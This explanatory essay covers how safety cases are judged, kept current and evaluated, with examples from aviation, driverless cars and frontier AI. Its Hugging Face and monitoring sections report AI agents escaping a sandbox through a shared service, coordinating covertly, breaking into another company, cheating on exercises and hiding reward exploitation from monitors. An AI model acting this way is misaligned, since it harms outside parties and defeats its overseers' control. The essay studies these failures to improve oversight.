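Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts throughout a safety case. In 2025 they withdrew that advice for general use because the resulting confidence in the top-level claim was always very low, whatever the argument. Under these rules, a developer could also raise that confidence by leaving claims out, because every extra claim that carries any doubt lowers it.

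Their new method uses different rules depending on why an argument has several claims. The following results are for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the claims are related | Calculation | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their relationship is unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply | 61.2% |
| All are needed, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later claims once the earlier ones are true | 76.1% |
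| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| The strongest covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole problem, and they fail independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can matter far more than whether a claim deserves 80% or 85% confidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the reviewer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent and sufficient together, the rule reduces this to about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone, even though the analysis found nothing wrong.

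Odd results of this kind are common. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report (journal version 2017). Five methods used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used theories that separate disbelief from a lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reworked the inventors' own examples and found implausible results for nine of the methods. They had no suitable example to rework for the other three.

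Several methods let good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about another. In one example, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them was very poor. One method still scored the top safety claim at 0.765 out of 1, compared with 0.801 when that evidence was good. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 0.079, even though the system and the evidence were the same.

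Another method gave about 89% confidence in a system's safety when the reviewer was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the reviewer's confidence in the list was only 0.1%. A third method scored a hazard log on whether someone independent had checked it, and whether there was a record of training and information on the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high score for their log, because a record of their incompetence counts as information on competence.

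The inventors offered little evidence that their methods worked. One ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used it both to set the method's parameters and to test them. Another surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, such as whether different analysts get similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores later have fewer accidents. They conclude that nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service, though they do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong.

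Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because reviewers calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic. A reviewer who had almost no confidence in the hazard list would already have rejected the argument. This is a fair reply to the extreme cases, but it means the earlier check provides the protection and the calculated confidence adds little. The check also helps less with a claim that is weak but not hopeless. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 60%, a simple average is still 93%.

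Few practitioners seem to want such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on assurance cases, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves now give the calculations a modest role, such as comparing two versions of an argument or finding the part that most needs work. In slides from a panel, NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, says the calculations are for exploring trade-offs rather than delivering a verdict. An evaluator gives the verdict in a signed statement, taking responsibility for judging the system safe or unsafe.

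### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases. *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains how to judge confidence in a claim from the arguments for and against it and the doubts that remain.

The reviewer first checks that each claim follows from the claims below it, together with a side claim that states what else must be true. The reviewer then weighs the evidence by how much it distinguishes a good system from a bad one, not by how confident one feels after seeing it. In an invented example, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. After a pass, the reviewer is 99.5% confident that the program is correct. The tests are weaker evidence than this figure suggests, because the reviewer was already 98.5% confident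 before them and a third of incorrect programs also pass. The main fault was in the procedure for deciding whether an output was right. When the developers also had to show that the specification was testable, the share of incorrect programs that passed fell to 13%.

The next task is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false or inadequately supported. In the braking car's safety case, one claim is that 600 track runs are a fair sample of how pedestrians enter the car's path, and the evidence is video of real crossings. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as other video in which many people turn back halfway, which the dummies in the runs never did. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as all the video coming from one sunny week. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the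 claim. The video might be accurate and match the runs perfectly, but show only where people walked and not whether the car's camera could have seen them.

Until somebody answers a defeater, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument, or judge that the risk is small and accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

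The aim is an indefeasible argument, one that no credible new information would overturn. This standard is demanding and may be impossible to meet for frontier models. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a developer relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack but has some doubt about the monitoring, it has to assess the risk from that doubt, which depends on attacks that nobody can predict. They suggest relying more on resilience, so that the harm stays limited even if the monitoring fails.

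Rueß and Burton suggest that developers should become "as certain/confident as reasonably possible", by analogy with the British rule for reducing risk. This standard would stop developers from ignoring doubts that take little effort to resolve, but it doesn't settle what they should do about a large doubt that would take a lot of effort to resolve.

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers who lack time to investigate every defeater start with those that are likely to be true, would do the most damage to the argument, and take little effort to investigate. To estimate how likely each defeater is, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make forecasts, see a summary of one another's answers, and revise their own. The experts were 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to play 40 different roles. On 100 public forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities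 matched the outcomes better than those of the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then rated most of the defeaters in the cyber argument 62% to 73% likely to be true. The exception was that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, which the panel rated 19% likely.

Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage over human experts. But agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the answers are right, since the copies share the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. The defeaters also have no known answers to check the estimates against, unlike the forecasting questions. The estimates may be good enough for deciding what to investigate first, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

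### Fallacies in real safety cases

Reviewers can also look for errors of reasoning that are common in any kind of argument. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases, which covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, European air traffic management as a whole, and a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They found faulty reasoning in all three and used these errors to draw up a list of fallacies for reviewers to check against.

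One fallacy on the list is arguing from ignorance. A carmaker commits it by saying that a hazard is under control because nobody has reported an accident, when nobody has looked for near misses. Another is assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is, although two sound parts can interact dangerously, as the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander did. An argument can also use an unrepresentative sample, give a figure to more decimal places than the data support, or leave out evidence that points the other way.

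Some fallacies depend on a word changing its meaning. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a safety case that uses "uplift" more strictly near the top of the argument than further down. A reader could accept each step and still reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Barrett and colleagues also warn about circular arguments, such as using an evaluation to show that a model lacks an ability when the evaluation was designed on the assumption that models lack it.

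A checklist helps a reviewer notice fallacies, but a fallacy in the argument does not show that the system is unsafe. An argument without fallacies can also depend on a false statement. For example, a reviewer has to know about an aircraft to notice that one of its pipes is hotter than the safety case assumes.

### Nimrod

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 is the standard example of a safety case that nobody reviewed properly. The aircraft caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. Fuel and this pipe had been dangerously close to each other for decades.

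BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case included an entry for a fire in that part of the aircraft. But it treated a fuel leak there as improbable, despite the fleet's long history of leaks, and the risk was classed as tolerable.

The safety case was also unfinished. In 2004 BAE Systems presented the work to its customer as complete, although it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. QinetiQ, the adviser, should have caught this, but its representative supported signing off the work without having read the reports. The ministry's team then disposed of the outstanding hazards without examining them properly.

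Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In his view, a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work.

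Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, one serious open hazard would have left the top claim of the Nimrod safety case unsupported. A reviewer could have justified sending the case back just by counting the open hazards, without a subtle calculation of confidence. But the rule would not have helped an adviser who had not read the reports.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She contrasts this with hazard analysis, in which engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod team fits her description well, because it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

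Supporters of safety cases largely accept that the danger is real. Barrett and colleagues agree that a developer writing about its own product has a motive to conclude that it is safe. They propose dividing the work as a court does between defence and prosecution, with the developer arguing as strongly as it can for safety and other people trying to find what is wrong. People inside the team would challenge the case first, then colleagues who did not write it, then outsiders, with revisions after each round. They cite an outside review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident, a danger its developers had missed.

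The comparison with a court is only partly reassuring. A prosecutor can demand evidence, does not work for the defendant, and argues before a judge who has no stake in the outcome. But an outside reviewer of an AI model often sees only what the developer chooses to share, and the developer usually makes the final decision. QinetiQ's independence from BAE Systems achieved nothing. Independent review is more convincing if the reviewers can see the underlying evidence, have enough time to study it, and can delay a release.

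Written dissent, which OpenAI's training guidelines now require before a run, leaves a record, so if a dissenter predicts a failure and managers proceed anyway, the managers cannot later say that nobody raised it. But dissent can also become a routine in which someone writes a page of familiar worries and everyone else carries on.

A stronger requirement is to develop a counter-case, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggest as a way to try to refute the claim under review. Someone writing a counter-case for the Nimrod would have had to explain how fuel could reach a hot pipe, and would have had good reason to look up the record of leaks. This comes close to what Leveson wants, since it gives at least one person the job of showing that the system is unsafe. The counter-case can be as biased as the original, but a decision-maker who reads both will at least see the evidence that each side would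 prefer to omit.

A developer could also test how well its reviewers find mistakes by planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine genuine mistakes. If genuine mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 15 genuine mistakes in total, and about six remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because the developer can only plant kinds of mistake it has already thought of.

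## Keeping the argument true after deployment

Using the system may reveal a mistake that every reviewer missed. Changes in the world can also make a sound argument false. The braking car's safety case assumes that its hazard analysis found all credible hazards, and that 600 track runs are a fair sample of how pedestrians enter the road. A new tram stop in the middle of a street could make the second assumption false even if the car hasn't changed.

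A lack of accidents is weak evidence that the assumptions still hold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which people relax safeguards for sensible reasons, nothing bad happens, and the safety margin shrinks unnoticed. The paper's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera and a neural network. In good weather, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline than its safety case allows so that it clears the runway sooner.

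Suppose the aircraft starts to veer once in 100 trips along the runway, and two independent safeguards each fail to correct it once in 100 times. It then leaves the runway once in a million trips. If operators relax both safeguards until each fails once in 30 times, the rate rises to one in 90,000, about 11 times as high. An airport with 1,000 trips a month would average seven and a half years between accidents. But the safeguard that acts first would fail about every three months instead of every ten, so staff who counted its failures could notice the change much sooner than by counting accidents.

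### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, calls for safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement breaches the limit, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument.

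Many useful measurements are not safety indicators. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes corners, but a safety case may contain no claim that depends on it. A 1% miss rate for one camera becomes an indicator only once engineers work out how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. Indicators can also measure people's work, for example by counting maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of slides, lists three things to check with indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected.

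The maker of the braking car could use indicators such as these:

| | Needless braking | Unfamiliar crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Full braking with nobody ahead and a vehicle close behind, counted from video that the cars save whenever they brake | Share of crossings, in a random monthly sample of 2,000 from the cars' video, in which the pedestrian moves in a way no dummy did on the track |
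| Limit | One per million kilometres | 0.5%, or ten in the sample |
| Claim it would overturn | The risk from hard braking in front of close traffic is within its limit | The 600 track runs are a fair sample of how pedestrians enter the car's path |

The limit for needless braking applies to the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane point out that one event in one car may be one that the safety case allows for. If the fleet covers five million kilometres a month and brakes needlessly at exactly the permitted rate, it will average five events a month. An alarm set at ten events would then go off falsely in about 3% of months, but it would catch a fleet with double the permitted rate in only about 54% of months. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch that fleet in 78% of months, but would also cause a false alarm in 13% of months when the rate is at its limit.

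The limit for unfamiliar crossings comes from the safety case, which claims that the program commands full braking in time in at least 99.5% of encounters. If the carmaker assumes the worst about every kind of crossing it has not tested, the claim is no longer supported once more than 0.5% of real crossings are of untested kinds. This can happen however well the car did on the track, and before anyone is hurt. Staff must sample crossings from the raw video, because the detector's reports omit anyone it missed.

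### When to reopen the case

A breached indicator is one reason to reopen a safety case. A new version of the system is another, since every claim based on tests of the old version needs new evidence or an argument that the old evidence still applies. A new use is also a reason, for example when a carmaker starts selling in a country with different streets or a developer connects a chatbot to its customers' email.

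An incident should reopen the safety case even if the rate of incidents is within its limit. The braking car's safety case allows for the car occasionally hitting somebody who runs out from behind a van. But a single collision with somebody standing in plain view in daylight may be enough to show that part of the argument is wrong.

The developer also has to decide what the system may do while people revise the argument. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI then restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume.

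### Dynamic safety cases

Tracking all this by hand would be slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which developers revise as the system and its surroundings change. The term comes from earlier aviation work by Denney and Pai's group, who suggested connecting system monitoring to changes in the safety argument.

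Denney and Pai have begun to build such connections into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. Each indicator links to the claims, assumptions, requirements or evidence it concerns. They also connect indicators to a model of how accidents happen and how well each safeguard prevents them, so that engineers can see which claim has failed and estimate how much the risk has changed. A claim can fail while the risk stays acceptable, as when an aircraft on a wide, dry runway strays further than its safety case allows. Engineers could then correct the safety case without changing the aircraft.

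Software can do the counting, compare the results with the limits, and mark every claim that depends on a failed claim. It could also detect when a claim about version 4.3 of the braking software relies on a trial of version 4.2. People still have to judge whether new evidence is good enough and look for hazards that no indicator covers. Denney and Pai's 2024 paper mainly addresses how to measure a change in risk. It leaves open which safeguards operators may safely relax and how to revise the system and its argument together. Its implementation is also preliminary.

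### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with the authorities.

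Exponent traced the dragging to the software misclassifying the collision as a side impact. Its designers had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not detect this because of a map error. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the woman's legs were in a camera's view, and that the car stopped only because it detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

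The design depended on the assumption that moving out of traffic after a collision makes people safer. That assumption is reasonable only if the car has correctly detected where everybody is. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and might have corrected the mistake, but the car had waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suspects that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets influenced the design.

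Exponent's account of the first impact is less convincing. Exponent concludes that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the impact. But it also calculates that the car would have avoided her completely if it had given a braking command when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car gave the command 0.25 seconds before the impact. Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it accepts that an attentive one would not have driven on without investigating.

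Cruise's response was a separate failure. One remote worker had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and another had seen the car pulling over, but Cruise at first classed the crash as minor. An engineer told the response team that the car had moved with her underneath only at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. A safety argument that relies on remote staff also depends on their information reaching the people who can stop the fleet.

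More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day, but its representatives did not mention it. They played or tried to play a video, then waited for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but the firm had not interviewed the officials. It also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the initial collision.

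Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case", and the company kept its driverless cars on California's roads until the state suspended its permit on 24 October. The crash was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. That record is evidence about how often the cars hit people, but the fleet had apparently had only one real test of what they do afterwards, and had failed it. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

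### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI ran the models without the usual safeguards because it intended them to stay inside a sandbox.

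The argument for running the tests this way seems to have been roughly that agents in the sandbox could not reach the internet or, unless OpenAI allowed it, one another. That would keep them from harming anyone outside, so OpenAI could leave other safeguards off to see what they could do. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found unknown flaws in a service that many sandboxes shared, and they used the service to exchange messages and get online.

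The tests depended too much on isolation. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. It also left out the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain models in its products. OpenAI later found that its usual instructions and the software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same exercises.

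Evidence against the isolation claim appeared weeks before the breach. An agent reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool also raised an alert on 27 June. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know the agents had been using the service as a message board. The agents were online again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

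OpenAI could have used a simple indicator: the number of times a sandboxed agent reaches the internet, with a limit of zero. The agents would have breached that limit on 26 May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI would have lost its justification for leaving the other safeguards off on the same day. This is easier to see in hindsight. The main problem was reporting rather than measurement, because a team did spot the internet access, but OpenAI had no reliable way to get that finding to the people whose decisions depended on isolation.

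### The monitoring replay

At the end of October, OpenAI reported that it had replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through an expanded monitoring system. According to The Tribune, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes an alert at that point would have given its staff time to stop them.

The company ran this test itself, on an incident it had been studying for three months. It had already used what it learned to improve its monitors' detection of the same kinds of behaviour. NDTV Profit cautions that the replay does not show that the system would catch every similar incident in time. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the June alert had not prevented the breach.

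A live incident in September is better evidence that the monitoring works. During a training run, a model got onto the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the isolation had failed again, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

For some kinds of work, the new system can also measure what it misses. Lightweight classifiers screen the activity first, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they pass to a more thorough AI reviewer. If the classifiers pass a million items in a month and the reviewer finds ten bad ones among the 50,000 it receives, the classifiers let through about 200 bad items that month. OpenAI could turn this number into an indicator by setting a limit on it and tying it to a claim about how much the classifiers catch.

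The estimate's accuracy depends on the reviewer's, and the reviewer relies partly on the models' written reasoning. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents exploit a reward while concealing this in their reasoning. To avoid encouraging concealment, the company does not reduce a model's reward when a misalignment monitor flags it during training. Training may therefore continue to reward the misconduct.

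### Adding a test, or tracing the claim

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same hacking exercises. This is the usual test-driven response, and it is sensible because the company can run the test on every later model. But a model could pass the test and still break out during some other task.

The systematic response is to ask which claim was wrong and what else depended on it. OpenAI did much of this. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, so this monitoring no longer depends on the isolation claim. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

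The same question applies to the test scores. A score measures an agent's hacking ability only if the agent worked alone and solved the exercise. These agents shared discoveries, and most of them found the right answer by cheating, which OpenAI's marking program did not check for. Any inability argument that used scores from those runs would need another look, and a new test of whether models attack infrastructure would not reveal that need.

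For Cruise, the obvious test to add is one in which a dummy is thrown into the car's path from the next lane. Tracing the claim means examining everything the car does by itself after a collision. Koopman recommends that a car not move again until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. That rule would also apply to types of collision that nobody has thought to test.

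An assumption is harder to trace when nobody has written it down. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 hacking exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The tests apparently relied on an unwritten assumption that models would give up when a task was impossible. A team that reviewed the isolation claim in May might well have noticed the missing monitors, but it would have had less reason to look at the exercises.

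## Whether these methods make systems safer

British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s, so there has been time to find out whether the documents prevent accidents. The most convincing evidence would be that operators who wrote them later had fewer deaths and injuries than similar operators who did not. Evidence of an intermediate effect, such as a hazard that a team found and removed while writing the case, is weaker because the hazard might never have hurt anyone. The opinions of people who use safety cases are weaker still. These people may notice benefits that don't appear in statistics, but they may also be biased in favor of documents they spent a long time writing.

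Researchers have collected plenty of opinion, some evidence of intermediate effects and very little about accidents.

### A predicted fall in offshore deaths

The most impressive figure comes from HSE's 1995 evaluation of the offshore regulations. HSE found 13 installations whose safety cases gave each worker's yearly risk of death before and after a programme of improvements. Using these risks and the number of workers, it estimated that the improvements would reduce deaths on these installations by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

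HSE based this figure on risks calculated by the operators' own staff and contractors, not on a count of deaths. The "after" figures assumed that the operators would finish their planned work. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. An operator that overestimated all its risks by half would still get the right percentage, but one that overestimated the benefit of a new fire wall would not. Some managers surveyed for the same evaluation doubted how far anyone should rely on calculated deaths.

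Individual installations also differed widely from the average. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. No improvement was expected at one small, normally unmanned installation.

HSE thought the regulations were unlikely to be the only reason for the reduction, since new technology, other laws and the industry's own response to Piper Alpha had also contributed. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports the same estimate as a reduction of about 70% "through the safety case regime".

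### What happened to leaks

HSE said only the later record could show more firmly whether risk had fallen. Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to show a trend, but oil and gas leaks are common enough to show one, and a leak started the Piper Alpha disaster. British installations reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012. According to Energy Voice, the yearly total fell from a peak of over 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011.

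Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed the leaks from 1995 to 2011. After allowing for the number, type, age and location of installations and the depth of water, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, or about 41% over the whole period.

This fall is hard to link to safety cases. HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* has reports only from October 1992 onwards, eight months before the regulations took effect, so nobody can compare leak rates under the old rules with those under the new ones. Acheampong and colleagues instead used time as a proxy for the effect of the regulations. Anything else that improved steadily over those years would produce the same result.

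The trend also depends on what else the statistical model includes. The study used two standard models for counts, the Poisson and the negative binomial, the second of which allows for leaks being more unevenly spread than chance would make them:

| What the model includes besides the installations' features | Yearly change, Poisson | Yearly change, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | −3.2% | −3.6% |
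| Time and oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| Time, oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

Only the two figures in the top row are statistically significant. With the oil price included, the Poisson result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4% a year to a rise of about 2.5%, so the data do not support a confident conclusion about the regulations. Nor does this result show that oil prices explain the fall, because prices rose for much of the period and their effect is hard to separate from that of time.

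The timing also makes it harder to credit the regulations for the improvement. When Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately, the leak rate from 1996 to 2004 stayed between 5% below and 8% above its 1995 level. It was about 40% below that level from 2008 to 2010, so most of the improvement came more than a decade after the regulations. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which conflicts with the raw counts and suggests a problem in the data or the model.

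Safety cases might take a decade to work because operators replace old equipment slowly. They might also have reduced serious leaks sooner than minor ones, but the model does not separate the two. WiredGov's *OFFSHORE HYDROCARBON RELEASES DOWN IN 2001/2* (2003) carried HSE's announcement that major and significant leaks had fallen substantially over three years. Major leaks fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. The fall in major leaks is the better evidence for the regulations, because they were aimed at major accidents.

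But other things changed during the same years. North Sea production peaked in 1999 and then fell. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes a separate programme with targets for reducing major and significant leaks. When significant leaks fell from 85 to 73 in 2010–11, HSE's head of offshore safety credited Step Change, an industry initiative, according to Envirotech Online's *Threat to water quality from oil and gas leaks falls*. Acheampong and colleagues say only that the decline "coincides" with vigorous enforcement of the safety case regulations, while Energy Voice attributes it to the regulations.

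OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) reports 67 leaks in 2025, none of them major, down 27% from 92 in 2024. However, 11 of the 2025 leaks and 30 of the 2024 leaks were minor ones that operators had to report only under European rules. Without these, leaks fell from 62 to 56, or about 10%.

### Faults that somebody fixed

There is firmer evidence that reviewing safety cases led operators to change their installations. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent operators 588 formal notes about problems that would or might prevent it from accepting a case, and operators had resolved 545 of them. In a sample of the notes, almost 45% concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and the rest management.

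Some of the changes were substantial. The operator of one floating platform replaced six mooring lines after HSE warned that the mooring system could fail completely. Another operator agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The owner of a drilling rig failed to show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew the case, and the rig was no longer available for hire in British waters.

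HSE accepted all 225 cases for existing installations that it assessed before the November 1995 deadline. The notes and the withdrawn rig suggest that acceptance was not a formality, as does Oil & Gas Journal's report that HSE accepted many cases only after operators had committed to major improvements.

These changes do not show how many accidents were prevented, and an inspector with a good checklist might also have noticed the mooring lines. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between about £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the safety case regulations, including repairs and modifications, or roughly £5 million to £6 million for each of the 225 installations. Managers said the regulations had brought considerable benefits but could put a price on few of them.

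Between 2011 and 2016, nine British hospitals wrote safety cases for clinical pathways (the sequences of care patients go through) as part of the Safer Clinical Systems programme. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and Lamé, 2023) reports an evaluation based on 13 of the safety cases and 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders.

The safety cases listed a pathway's hazards in one place and sometimes revealed hazards that nobody had known about. The teams fixed some of the problems themselves, usually those confined to a single pathway. Frontline staff could not fix many of the others, so teams used the safety cases to ask senior leaders for support or money. The leaders could not remove some hazards either, because that would have meant changing the wider health system.

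Leaders also had to choose between spending money on a hazard that a safety case had predicted and spending it on a problem elsewhere in the hospital that had already harmed patients. They valued the detailed account of risk but were less confident that a safety case could assure them of a pathway's safety. They had some reason for doubt, because many teams had struggled with the methods of risk analysis.

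Documents and interviews cannot show whether fewer patients came to harm. That would require comparing injuries on these pathways with injuries on similar pathways where staff had spent the same amount of time on something else. Liberati and colleagues say health services should introduce the approach carefully and evaluate it rigorously before adopting it more widely.

### What the people who use them think

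For the offshore evaluation, researchers at Aberdeen University collected questionnaires from 1,102 workers, mostly at heliports. Of these, 72% said the requirement that every installation have an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing or reducing the risks, and fewer than 1% said it made them less confident. But almost a quarter of the workers thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and over a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing it. Some of the confidence was therefore based on a misunderstanding of what a safety case is.

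The researchers also interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Lord Cullen's report. The regulations carried out some of the report's main recommendations, so their effect is hard to separate from the report's, even in the managers' accounts. One manager said the regulations had forced the company "to go back to first principles". Others complained about paperwork, and a drilling company objected to writing separate cases for rigs of identical design.

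The paperwork has grown since. Thompson and Taylor, who work for a consultancy that advises offshore operators, wrote in 2018 that a safety case could exceed 800 pages, partly because rules require it to cover matters such as windows, lavatories and rest rooms. The number of safety case regulations rose from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015. Thompson and Taylor asked whether the growth had reduced risk or just kept consultants busy. This criticism carries some weight because it comes from consultants. They still wanted to keep safety cases, and wrote that preparing one during design is widely accepted to reduce the risk of major accidents. Both views rest on professional judgement rather than measurement.

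Software engineers have similarly mixed views. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who work on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. Seven valued how a clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. Three said writing the argument made people think more rigorously, for example by making them notice an assumption and ask whether they had evidence for it.

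Their main complaint was that large safety cases are hard to read and navigate. They also struggled to keep the documents up to date as the software changed, and to find people who could write a convincing argument. Some worried that a manufacturer free to design its own argument could leave out whatever did not suit it.

Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, whom they found through personal contacts and at conferences and workshops on software safety. People who think safety cases are a waste of time are less likely to attend such events or to spend an hour discussing them. The interviews are therefore more useful for learning how safety cases might help than for estimating how often they do.

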